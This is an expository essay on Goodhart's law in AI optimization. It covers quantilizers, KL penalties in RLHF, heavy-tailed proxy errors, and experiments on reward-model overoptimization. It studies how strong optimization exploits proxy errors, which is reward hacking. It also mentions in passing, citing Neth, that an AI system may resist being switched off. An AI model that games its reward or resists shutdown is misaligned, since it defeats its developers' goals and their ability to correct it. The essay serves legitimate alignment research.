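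One answer is to provide a safe default. In the game with explosions, the episode ends harmlessly if the guardrail rejects every action. Some situations have no such option. Rejecting every maneuver isn't safe for an autopilot, because the plane is still in flight. If some theory in the set predicts a crash whatever the autopilot does, worst-case reasoning provides no basis for choosing a maneuver.

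Deferring to a supervisor deals with that case, provided the supervisor knows what to do. Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to its mentor when all its own plans have a worst-case value of 0. The mentor can also widen the range of things the agent is willing to do, because an event the mentor has caused is no longer unprecedented. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could similarly reduce overcaution by demonstrating harmless behavior. Cohen and Hutter warn against relying on a mentor who only steps in when something looks wrong, since people may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster. They have more trust in a mentor who chooses the actions, because a person is unlikely to cause a complicated failure by accident.

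The chooser can also extend the known region in stages by testing options slightly beyond it and updating on the results. Suppose that a known option is worth 3, that m = 0, s = 2 and ℓ = 1, and that the chooser only tries options whose estimate minus two standard deviations is at least 0. Then 3ρ must be at least 4√(1 − ρ²), so ρ must be at least 0.8 and the distance from the known option at most 0.67. An option 3 units away is out of reach at first, but the chooser can get there in five steps if each new option also turns out to be worth 3.

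This works well when the proxy fails gradually. If V = U − 0.01U³ and the chooser raises U one unit at a time from 4, the results are 3.36, 3.75, 3.84 and then 3.57 at U = 7. The chooser can go back to 6 after losing less than 0.3. But with the break at U = 6, small steps give no warning. Results rise steadily to 3.0, and the first option past the boundary is worth −10, however short the last step was. A chooser who can recover from that loss will know roughly where the break is and can stay below it, but if the loss is irreversible, the chooser learns this too late to use it.

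## The reply that optimization should be limited

A chooser can also keep its estimates as they are and limit how hard it selects on them, because strong optimization leads to options where the proxy may fail. If the proxy is reliable on ordinary options, one that scores moderately well is probably a sound choice. The chooser doesn't have to know where the proxy breaks or how to measure unfamiliarity, but it needs a source of ordinary options.

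### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a chooser of this kind, the quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction f. With f = 1%, it could draw 10,000 actions from the trusted distribution and pick one of the best 100 at random. At f = 100% it imitates the person, and as f approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

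MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system that must make money on the stock market. A maximizer with no other goal would cause a market crash if that raised its profits. Human traders very rarely cause crashes, so a quantilizer based on their behavior would rarely cause one either.

To see how rarely, let P(a) be the probability of option a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer drops everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest until the probabilities add up to 1. No option therefore becomes more than 1/f times as probable as before:

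Q(a) ≤ P(a)/f.

Now let e(a) be the amount by which the estimate for option a exceeds its true value, or 0 if the estimate is not too high. If the average of e under the trusted distribution is at most c, then

Σ Q(a)e(a) ≤ (1/f) × Σ P(a)e(a) ≤ c/f.

The quantilizer's expected overestimate is at most c/f, even if an adversary who knows f chooses where to place the errors.

Counting underestimates as 0 is essential. Suppose half the options are overestimated by 10 and the other half underestimated by 10. The plain average error is 0, but a quantilizer with f = 50% might pick only overestimated options. With underestimates counted as 0, c is 5, and the bound correctly allows an overestimate of 10.

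Taylor states the result for costs that the proxy leaves out. As MIRI summarizes it, choosing from the top 10% multiplies the expected cost by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100. She also shows that quantilizing is the best strategy with this guarantee. If a rule picked some option more than 1/f times as often as the trusted distribution does, and all the error were in that option, the overestimate would exceed c/f. Any rule with the guarantee must therefore stay within this cap for every option. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under the cap because it picks the best options as often as the cap allows before moving to worse ones.

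The same reasoning applies to an ordinary search of limited size. If a chooser draws n options from the trusted distribution and takes the best one, it picks any given option at most n times as often as a single draw would, so its expected overestimate is at most cn.

### The example with the break

In the example with the break at U = 6, we can use the ordinary distribution of options as the trusted distribution and U/2 as the estimate of true value. Let the error be the difference between U/2 and the average true value of options with score U. The error is 0 for scores below 6 and averages about 13.2 for scores above 6. Since 1.1 options in 100,000 score above 6, the average error over all options, c, is about 0.000145.

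| Fraction f | Predicted value | Limit on overestimate, c/f | True value, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.88 | 0.015 | 1.87 |
| 0.1% | 2.38 | 0.145 | 2.24 |
| 0.01% | 2.80 | 1.45 | 1.35 |
| 0.001% | 3.17 | 14.5 | −10 |

In the first three rows the overestimate equals the limit, because all the bad options are in the top fraction and the quantilizer picks each of them 1/f times as often as before. In the last row the top fraction contains only bad options.

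A random option is worth about 0 on average, so moderate selection improves on it a lot. The true value peaks at about 2.24 when f is near 0.07% and falls back to 0 when f is about 0.005%. But these figures depend on where the break is, and the chooser hasn't seen it. If the break were at U = 5, choosing from the top 0.1% would give −0.2, and the best result would be about 1.6, at f = 1%. If it were at U = 7, even choosing from the top 0.001% would give 2.7.

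The chooser therefore needs an independent way to bound c. Suppose it has seen 1,000 ordinary options, all of them good. If more than 0.3% of options were bad, a sample this large would include at least one bad option over 95% of the time, so 0.3% is a reasonable upper limit. If the chooser also knows that bad options are worth no less than −10, then c is at most about 0.036. At f = 1%, the guaranteed value is 1.9 − 3.6 = −1.7, which is worse than picking at random. At f = 10%, it is about 0.9, close to the best the chooser can guarantee.

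With 10,000 good observations and no bad ones, the limit on c would be about a tenth as high. Choosing from the top 1% would then guarantee about 1.5. So the amount of selection the evidence can justify grows roughly in proportion to the number of observations.

Demski finds this feature of quantilizers appealing. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* he notes that greater certainty about the utility function makes it safe to optimize more. He infers that an explicit representation of uncertainty justifies only limited optimization unless it is perfectly accurate. He allows that this may be wrong and would like to understand why if so.

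A Bayesian can point out that if the chooser's probabilities for the position of the break are correct, picking the option with the highest posterior mean does at least as well on average as any quantilizer. A chooser who knew about the break at 6 would get 3.0 by picking an option just below it, compared with 2.24 for the best quantilizer. Quantilizing gives up that difference in exchange for a guarantee that requires only a bound on the average error, not a correct probability for every possible break.

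### The KL penalty

Developers of language models often use a softer limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a reward model to people's judgments of a language model's outputs, then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. To keep it from drifting too far, they subtract a penalty for divergence from the base policy π₀, the distribution of outputs before this training. The new policy π maximizes

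average U − β × KL(π, π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. The probabilities must add up to 1, so a multiplier λ enforces that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to the probability of each output y to zero gives

U(y) − β(ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0,

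and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(U(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

This has the form of Bayes' rule. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and colleagues, 2022), the base policy is the prior, and the evidence is the assumption that the output is optimal. When β is large, the evidence is weak and the policy stays near π₀. The penalty therefore shrinks behavior toward the base policy the way the posterior mean shrinks an estimate toward m.

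The prior here, though, describes what the policy does, not how much its outputs are worth. Two equally rare outputs with the same reward get the same treatment, even if one is excellent and the other is terrible.

In the example with the break, U has a standard deviation of 1.41 under the base policy. The penalized policy keeps this spread and raises the average score to 2/β. The results are:

| β | KL divergence | Predicted value | Chance that U is above 6 | True value, on average |
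|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2% | 0.97 |
| 0.625 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.4% | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 7.9% | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 24% | −0.72 |
| 0.333 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 50% | −3.8 |

Moderate optimization again helps and stronger optimization does harm, but the best result is only about 1.3. A quantilizer with a divergence of 4 picks from the top 1.8% and gets about 1.7, while the KL penalty gets 0.95 at the same divergence.

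KL divergence averages the logarithm of the change in probability and doesn't cap the change for any single option. At β = 0.5, scores above 6 become about 7,000 times as common. The quantilizer with the same divergence makes no option more than 55 times as common.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The lack of a cap matters most when the proxy's error has a heavy tail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that in this case, even with a KL penalty, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base policy.

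For example, suppose that under the base policy the error exceeds r with probability 1/r², and that outputs with extreme errors have ordinary true values. Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion outputs. A new policy could imitate the base policy but produce such an error once in a thousand outputs. Its average reward would be at least 1,000 higher than the base policy's, while its KL divergence from the base policy would be only about 0.02.

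A more extreme version does even better. Errors above ten billion have a probability of 10⁻²⁰ under the base policy. A policy that produces such an error once in 100,000 outputs gains at least 100,000 in reward, with a divergence of about 0.0003. The reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks toward 0, so no value of β is high enough to prevent this. In the formula for the best policy, Z is infinite, because exp(U/β) grows faster than the tail of U shrinks.

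If errors are normal with standard deviation 1, raising the average error by G requires a divergence of at least G²/2. Raising it by 1,000 would therefore require a divergence of at least 500,000, which any serious penalty on divergence would rule out.

The word "catastrophic" may overstate what the theorem proves. The new policy behaves like the base policy almost all the time, so in this example the developer loses little more than the benefit of training. But if the extreme outputs were also very harmful, producing them one time in a thousand could be a disaster.

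Whether weakening the penalty helps depends on how the error is related to the target as well as on the error's tails. Kwa and colleagues show that with light-tailed errors the best policies become arbitrarily useful as the penalty weakens, but this can't be true of every light-tailed error. In the example with the break at U = 6, the errors have light tails, and a weaker penalty still ruins the result because all the large errors are at high scores. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward may differ, since heavy tails are common in real applications.

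### Base policies that are predictions

So far we have assumed that the trusted distribution is exactly the one the chooser wants to stay close to. But a language model's base policy is usually a prediction of what people would write, learned from examples. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an agent is penalized for departing from a Bayesian imitation of a trusted person instead of from the person's actual policy.

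A Bayesian imitator averages over many hypotheses about the person. Suppose the person would never perform a certain harmful action, but the imitator assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to the hypothesis that, in some unusual situation, the person would perform it at every step. If an agent in that situation performs the action at every step, the imitator gives the whole sequence a probability of at least one in 10,000, so the total KL divergence is at most ln 10,000, or about 9.2, however many steps the agent takes. If each step earns a reward of 1 and β is 1, a thousand steps earn 1,000 for a penalty of at most about 9.2. The divergence from the person's actual policy would be infinite, so an agent penalized for that divergence would never perform the action.

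The inequality that limited a Bayesian's log loss also guarantees that the agent incurs only a low penalty for behaving as any hypothesis in the prior predicts. Cohen and colleagues explain that the optimizer can use obscure possibilities that the imitator isn't confident enough to rule out.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person gives it. If the true model is among the plausible ones, no action gets a higher probability than the person would give it. The divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as the divergence from the person, so the penalty is at least as strong as the one the designers wanted. They summarize the change as a move from "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do" to "Don't do anything I might never do".

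The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose that under one plausible model the person takes action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, and under another the reverse. The lowest probabilities are 10% and 10%, so the imitator asks for help 80% of the time. No policy can then have a divergence from the imitator below ln 5, or about 1.6, and this minimum rises as the models disagree more. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no policy close to such an imitator, and that the continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback.

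Quantilizers have the same weakness if their trusted distribution is learned. A quantilizer with f = 0.01% caps an action's probability at 10,000 times the probability the imitator gives it, even if the imitator is wrong about the person. If the imitator gives a probability of one in a million to an action the person would never take, the quantilizer may take it 1% of the time.

### Building a quantilizer

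According to MIRI, a quantilizer's behavior depends strongly on how the designer specifies the trusted distribution. Human actions are the natural choice, but they are useful only if they are mostly safe in the given situation and cover the kind of task the system has to do. *Quantilization* (2024), an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, one contributor said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

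Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose that half of all ordinary actions do 1,000 units of unmeasured good and half do 1,000 units of unmeasured harm. Imitating people is harmless on average because the two cancel. But c is 500, so at f = 1% the bound allows an overestimate of 50,000, although no error here can exceed 1,000. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out that the quantilizer might choose only from the harmful half.

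Limiting each choice can also fail to limit a series of choices. Consider a lock with ten dials, each with ten digits, that must never open. A person who sets the dials at random will open it on average once in ten billion attempts. If a quantilizer with f = 10% sets each dial separately, its top tenth is a single digit, so it can open the lock on every attempt. Each correct digit is then only ten times as likely as under random setting, but these factors multiply across the ten dials and make the full combination ten billion times as likely.

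If the harms of the separate choices add up, the total is still at most ten times what it would have been. Harm that depends on a combination of choices can exceed that limit. Applying the quantilizer once to the whole sequence would restore the limit, but then the system has to rank complete plans in advance and commit to one.

### Lost performance and competition

The cap also applies to good options. If one plan in ten billion would solve a problem, a quantilizer with f = 0.1% will choose it at most once in ten million attempts. It can considerably improve on a competent person's usual work, but it is poor at finding plans that people would almost never think of. Taylor suggests a partial solution, a variant that limits the system's impact within a chosen domain and leaves it freer elsewhere, but this requires the designer to know which domain needs protecting.

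Limits also put careful choosers at a disadvantage where the proxy stays reliable. If its usual relationship to true value held everywhere, choosing from the top 0.001% would give 3.2 on average, and choosing from the top 0.1% would give 2.4. A company that selected harder would do a third better than its cautious competitor, and its results would not show that it was taking a risk. Someone may therefore have to enforce the limit, though this disadvantage doesn't weaken the bound.

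Neth considers a more flexible policy he calls chill optimization. The chooser pursues the best available proxy, stops as soon as the true value starts to fall, and then looks for a better proxy. The chooser only needs to know whether the true value is rising or falling, not its exact amount. Karwowski and colleagues proposed a similar early-stopping rule for reinforcement learning in 2024.

Random selection makes this policy more workable in the example with the break. A chooser who raised U in small steps got no warning before the first loss. A quantilizer that gradually lowers f will pick a bad option about once in 900 choices at f = 1% and once in 90 at f = 0.1%. If a few losses of that size are survivable, they will reveal the problem while the average result is still good.

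Neth acknowledges that it is often hard to know even the direction of change. Harm may appear late, and the true value may fall for reasons unrelated to the proxy. Institutions may have legal reasons to keep using a proxy they know is failing, and an AI system may resist being switched off. He still thinks this last problem is easier to solve than building an ideal proxy for every situation.

### Unlimited successors

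A limited optimizer might build an unlimited one. MIRI raises this objection to satisficers, agents that accept any plan above some threshold, because building a maximizer is a very effective way to pass a threshold. A quantilizer is less likely to do this if handing decisions to a maximizer is rare under the trusted distribution. If one human action in a million does so, a quantilizer with f = 0.1% will do it at most once in a thousand choices.

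That may be acceptable for a single decision, but over a thousand independent decisions at that rate, the chance of at least one such handover is about 63%. The argument also depends on delegation being rare among ordinary actions, which is doubtful if the people in question regularly hand work to automated systems.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants to save the world and deliberately starts a sub-agent whose only aim is to make money. The sub-agent might propose plans that appear only to make money but would destroy the world to make more. They warn that an agent can also start another optimizer by accident, because a search through a rich enough space of plans may find one that contains an optimizer. How well a quantilizer avoids such plans depends on how common they are under the trusted distribution, and nothing about the proxy implies that they are rare near the top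 of the ranking.

### Whether a capable agent would search so hard

All these proposals assume that something has to hold the optimizer back. The AI researcher Alex Turner questions whether a capable agent would look for the highest-rated option in the first place. In his example, a raffle winner chooses between one book worth 10 and many widgets worth 1 each. The winner estimates the book's value with an error of standard deviation 1 and each widget's value with an error of standard deviation 4. With 100 widgets, the highest widget estimate is about 11 on average, so the winner will often choose that widget over the book.

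Turner argues that an agent can avoid rating a vast number of plans and taking the top one if it understands the danger of doing so. He cares about his brother, though surely not in a way that matches his brother's own values perfectly, but he is confident that he would not bring about a future his brother would hate, even if he became far more intelligent. If he chose a plan for improving himself by rating a vast number and taking the top one, it might well be worse than doing nothing. He knows this, so he would not choose that way. Billions of people care about each other with similarly imperfect motives, which he takes as evidence against the view that any imperfection leads to disaster under strong optimization.

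An obvious answer is that people don't search hard enough to find the worst cases, and that evolution specifically shaped their concern for relatives. Turner replies that evolution explains how the motive arose but not why it works, and that "powerful search" needs a clearer definition before anyone can assume advanced agents will do it. But his evidence is mostly introspective and concerns humans at their present level of ability. He grants that people might find it hard to become more intelligent while keeping their values.

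If Turner is right, the limit on optimization comes from the agent's own judgment instead of a fixed f or β. The agent doesn't need to know where its evaluations fail, as long as it knows that extreme ratings from a huge search are suspect and has a better way of forming plans. But it must get that judgment from somewhere. If developers produce the agent by selecting among many possible policies for high reward, they have already run a strong search on a proxy, whatever kind of search the agent itself would choose.

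## Whether the tails of the proxy's error decide the dispute

The shrinkage formula assumes that the proxy's error is normally distributed, which makes very large errors almost impossible. A Bayesian can argue that the formula fails at extreme scores only because it underestimates how often large errors occur, and that a better model of the error would fix it. Whether this argument holds depends on whether the error is independent of the target.

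### Light and heavy tails

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) covers the case where the proxy's error is independent of the true value. The proxy is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and the chooser keeps only options with U of at least t. Thomas and Kwa work out how the average V of these options changes as t rises.

V keeps improving if the error has a light tail, meaning that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) approaches 0 as t rises, as it does for normal errors. For any level c, an option worth less than c needs an error above t − c to pass the threshold t, while an option worth more than c + 1 can pass with an error of t − c − 1. As t rises, the larger error becomes vanishingly rare compared with the smaller one, so the share of selected options worth less than c approaches 0. This holds for every c, so the average V of the selected options grows without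 limit, provided V has a finite mean and no upper limit.

Now suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x². At a threshold of 100, an option worth 0 needs an error of 100 and an option worth 2 needs an error of 98, so the better option is only 4% more likely to pass. With standard normal errors, the better option would be about 80 million times as likely to pass even at a threshold of 10. With the heavy tail, passing the threshold is almost no evidence about V. Thomas and Kwa prove that the average V of the options that pass then falls back to the prior mean as the threshold t rises. Their proof requires the error's tail to be heavier than exponential (in a slightly stronger technical sense) and the ratio of the error's tail to the target's to grow faster than t.

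If V also has a heavy tail, a very high score usually comes almost entirely from either V or the error, whichever has the heavier tail. So a heavy-tailed error does no harm if V's tail is heavier.

The AI Safety Camp team checked these results numerically. They assigned V and the error each a density that falls like exp(−|x|ᵇ), with its own b and a standard deviation of 1. Setting b = 2 gives the normal distribution, and smaller values give heavier tails. The expected V stayed bounded only when the error's b was at most 1 and V's b was larger than the error's. In the boundary case where V is normal and the error has b = 1, the expected V levels off at √2, or about 1.4, and does not fall afterward.

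In another check, the team drew a separate standard deviation for each option's error, and these standard deviations averaged about 3.3. The best options then had scores close to 0, and the expected V fell toward the prior mean as scores rose. When the team combined three heavy-tailed sources of error with different averages, the expected V rose and fell several times as scores rose, so a middling score could also be a bad sign.

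In all these cases selection stops helping, but it never does worse than picking at random. For any fixed error x, an option passes if V is at least t − x, and keeping only the higher values of V cannot lower their average. This is true for every x, so it is true overall. An independent error therefore cannot produce the −10 in the example with the break at U = 6.

### A rare wide error

This example shows how much a better error model can help. V is standard normal. The proxy's error is also normal, with a standard deviation of 30 for one option in 1,000 and 1 for the rest. The chooser cannot tell which options have the larger standard deviation.

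For an ordinary option the posterior mean is U/2, and for an option with the wide error it is U/901. The correct posterior mean averages the two, weighted by the probability of each kind given the score:

| Score U | Probability of the wide error | Correct posterior mean | Simple formula, U/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3% | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 2.44 | 2.5 |
| 5.4 | 6.4% | 2.53 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 27% | 2.18 | 3.0 |
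| 7 | 91% | 0.34 | 3.5 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 0.01 | 5.0 |

The correct posterior mean peaks near 2.5, at a score of about 5.4. In a search of a million options, someone who uses it picks an option near that score and gets about 2.5 on average. Someone who uses U/2 picks the top option, which scores about 97, and expects 49 but gets about 0.1. So shrinkage with the correct posterior mean works here, and it avoids the extreme options without a separate limit on the search.

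But a chooser who has seen the true values of 1,000 ordinary options may not know that the wide error exists, because there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of those options has it.

A rough guess is still much better than none. Suppose the chooser knows how wide the rare errors are but has to guess how common they are. The results for a million options are:

| Assumed share of wide errors | Score of chosen option | Predicted value | True value, on average |
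|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 (correct) | 5.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| None | 97 | 49 | 0.1 |

Guessing the share ten times too high loses 0.2, and guessing it ten times too low loses about 0.6. An error in the standard deviation matters even less. A chooser who has the share right but assumes a standard deviation of 10 instead of 30 picks a score of about 5.1 and gets nearly 2.5.

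The prior can be this rough because the scores themselves contain evidence. If every error were ordinary, about 11 of a million options would score above 6. The wide errors add about 420 more, some with scores no ordinary option could reach. The chooser can see this excess without knowing any true values. But a few options of extraordinary value would produce the same pattern, so the scores don't show whether the errors or the true values have the heavy tail. Learning the true values of two or three of the top options would settle that.

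This example also shows that an asymptotic result can mean little in practice. A mixture of two normal errors is light-tailed under Thomas and Kwa's definition, so V grows without limit as the threshold rises. But after falling, the posterior mean returns to 2.5 only at a score of about 2,280, which is 76 standard deviations even for the wide errors.

### Benign, weak and strong failures

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) addresses a related question by calculating the correlation between U and V within the top fraction of options ranked by U.

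They call the failure weak if further optimization becomes useless and strong if it becomes harmful. If V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation between V and the proxy is exactly 0 beyond some threshold and the average V stays constant, so the failure is weak. With normal distributions the correlation also approaches 0, but extremely slowly. If V and the error both have variance 1, it is 0.71 over all options and about 0.2 within the top millionth. The average V keeps rising, so a low correlation among the top options doesn't mean that further selection is useless.

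A strong failure occurs when V is bounded and the error follows a power law. As the threshold rises, the average V of the options that pass first rises, then falls sharply and returns to one half. This happens because a power-law error that exceeds a high threshold does so, on average, by an amount proportional to the threshold. Suppose the chance of an error above x is proportional to 1/x³, so that errors of at least x average 1.5x. At a threshold of 2, an option worth 0 needs an error of at least 2 to pass, and its average score if it passes is 3. An option worth 1 needs an error of only 1, and its average score if it passes is 2.5, so the worse options that pass have higher scores on average.

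El-Mhamdi and Hoang infer that with such errors, selecting a top fraction smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation over all options. For a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume that the target, V, has a fixed upper limit. In one of their examples where V also follows a power law, with a lighter tail than the error, selection becomes harmful only at about the top one in four million.

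In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) add a third category from later work by Majka and El-Mhamdi, which does not assume independence. The failure is benign if V has a heavier tail than the error, because optimization then remains useful. Maier et al. note that the proofs cover particular families of distributions, though the results suggest that the relative weight of the tails is the main factor.

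### Errors that depend on the target

If the proxy's error isn't independent of V, selection can do worse than picking at random, even if the proxy is right on average for every value of V. Thomas and Kwa set this as an exercise, and their solution uses a target whose high and low values are equally likely. If V is positive, the proxy is exact. If V is negative, the score is equally likely to be V² or 2V − V², which average to V. An option worth −10 therefore scores either 100 or −120.

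The chance of a value above v falls as e^(−v), so an option worth 100 is far rarer than one worth −10. Nearly every option that scores 100 or more is worth −10 or less, and their average value is about −11. As the score threshold rises, this average falls without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that unlimited harm is possible even if the error has the same mean and variance for every value of V, so checking only those two would not reveal the problem. In their construction, V is never positive, and the error's tail is slightly heavier where V is lower. A hard enough search therefore favors the worst values of V. The decline is very slow, though. At a threshold of m, the selected options are worth very roughly −√(ln m), or about −4 when m is a million.

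Dependence between the error and the target does not by itself make a correct posterior fail, since the general proof allows any relation between the two. In Thomas and Kwa's example, a chooser who knows how the proxy works finds that the posterior mean peaks at about 1.4, when U is near 3, and stops optimizing at that score. Some kinds of dependence are also easy to detect. Suppose V and the error are jointly normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of −0.6. Higher scores then go with lower values of V on average across the whole range, so a few thousand ordinary observations would show the pattern.

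Thomas and Kwa say that independence is a strong assumption and real cases violate it. More elaborate plans probably have larger effects, good or bad, and are also harder to evaluate, so V and the error both vary more. The dependence can also be favorable, because some very good plans, such as formal proofs, are easy to check. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* thinks independence is implausible in the cases people usually worry about, where the proxy behaves differently in different domains. For example, an expert can judge an ordinary research proposal well, but not one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The commenter does not expect the resulting error to look like independent noise.

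El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a case that fits this description. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose taste drifts toward whatever the user has already seen. The designers underestimate the drift, and they choose the version of the algorithm with the highest predicted satisfaction out of 100,000. Predicted and true satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8, yet the chosen version has a predicted score of about 61,100 and a true score of 986. The best version has a true score of about 56,500. The errors are heavy-tailed, but they come from one wrong number in the designers' model of the user. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence about practice.

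### Inferring an unseen tail

If everything depended on the error's tail, the chooser would want to estimate it from past errors. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, provides a standard method. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts y by which observations exceed a high threshold approximately follow

P(excess > y) = (1 + ky/b)^(−1/k),

where b sets the scale and k the shape. A positive k means a power law, k = 0 means an exponential tail, and a negative k means that there is a largest possible value.

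The shape is hard to estimate. With 1,000 known errors, the chooser might fit the curve to the largest 50, and if k is 0 the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√50, or 0.14. The data would then not clearly distinguish k = 0 from k = 0.25. But the two predict very different things further out:

| Excess over the threshold, in units of b | Probability if k = 0 | Probability if k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
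| 2 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 5 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 150 |
| 20 | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 1,300 |

The method can therefore support a modest extrapolation, and it can often show that a tail is not normal. It also assumes that the larger errors come from the same process as the ones in the sample. In the example with the wide error, 37% of samples of 1,000 contain only ordinary errors, and a curve fitted to one of those samples describes the ordinary errors well but not the larger ones.

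The weaker conclusion from the quantilizer example, that 1,000 good observations limit the share of bad options to about 0.3%, needs no such assumption. But it doesn't show how bad those options are or whether they are concentrated among the highest scores.

Maier and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about general-purpose AI systems. They argue that the tail of the error cannot be known because the developers' true goal cannot be written down mathematically, so nobody can determine in advance which kind of failure applies. The error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves out, so they regard strong failure as a plausible default. Since nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, they argue for a principled limit on optimization, such as stopping early to leave a safety margin or restricting the model's capacity.

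This argument is weakest where it moves from an unknown tail to a heavy one. People can judge many individual outcomes without being able to define their goal, so they can measure some of the proxy's errors directly, including errors at fairly high scores. It is also unclear how anyone would choose a safety margin from a point nobody can locate. A quantilizer avoids that difficulty because its bound requires only a limit on the average error under a trusted distribution. The narrower claim, that ordinary data may not show where the proxy fails, is much better supported. The example with the wide error is already such a case, and its failure is the kind that tail theory handles best.

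### The break at U = 6

In the example with the break, a bad option's error is U + 10, so large errors become rare as quickly as high scores do. The error's tail is therefore light, but all the large errors are at high scores, where the search finds them.

The scores don't reveal the break either, because it doesn't change the number of options that score above 6, whereas the wide errors added hundreds.

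Suppose a chooser facing the break is cautious about tails and assumes that one error in 1,000 is wide. It takes an option near 5.4 and gets 2.7. This good result is luck, because the stopping point depends on the assumed share of wide errors and not on the boundary at 6. If the break were at 5, the same caution would lead to −10. The chooser also loses this caution if it learns from the scores. After seeing a million scores with no surplus of high ones, it will correctly conclude that wide errors affect at most a few options in a million. The top-scoring option then looks best, so the chooser takes it and gets −10.

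Tail theory therefore settles the dispute when the error is independent of the target. Strong selection on a heavy-tailed proxy can achieve nothing, as critics say, but Bayesians are also right that a chooser who allows even roughly for large errors will stop in time. Kwa and colleagues found that, for independent errors, whether the tail is heavy or light also determines whether a KL penalty is enough.

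Tail theory does not settle cases where the regime changes, in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. Thomas and Kwa present their own result as an account of regressional Goodhart. A Bayesian can still call the change a fact about the error, because the error is defined as U − V and a complete model of it would include the drop at 6. But such a model has to specify how the error behaves at scores the chooser has not observed, and the chooser cannot learn this from the size of past errors or the number of high scores.

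## What experiments with learned reward models show

The break at U = 6 is invented, so it cannot show whether real proxies fail that way or whether the remedies work on them. Most measurements of real proxies come from the reward models that developers use to train language models. Researchers can search against a reward model as hard as their computing resources allow and then check the results.

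A reward model gives each response a score. In the usual training method, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^(−D)), where D is A's score minus B's. A one-point lead therefore means a 73% chance of being preferred.

The simplest search is best-of-n, in which a language model writes n responses and the chooser keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers usually estimate its KL divergence from the model's ordinary output as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.2 for 64 responses, 5.2 for 512, 8.4 for 12,500 and 10 for 60,000.

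### A gold model in place of people

Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every level of optimization, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labeled pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. As they optimized against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

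Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let V be the gold score minus its average before optimization. The curves that fitted were

best-of-n: V = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: V = d(α − β ln d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to 0 at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. So a proxy that gives its best result at a divergence of 4 (about 150 responses) would lose the whole gain at 16 (about 24 million). The second curve falls more slowly and returns to 0 at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak.

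Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing searches of up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The decline was therefore gradual enough to forecast, unlike the drop at U = 6. But the forecast relied on gold scores for the selected responses, because the proxy's scores kept rising and would not have revealed the decline.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal noise in the proxy could not cause the fall. They expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause and to be mostly responsible for the β term. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to favor length without limit.

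They did not test this interpretation separately. Independent heavy-tailed errors could also make V rise and then fall back, but Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed errors in existing reward models, which makes that explanation less likely here.

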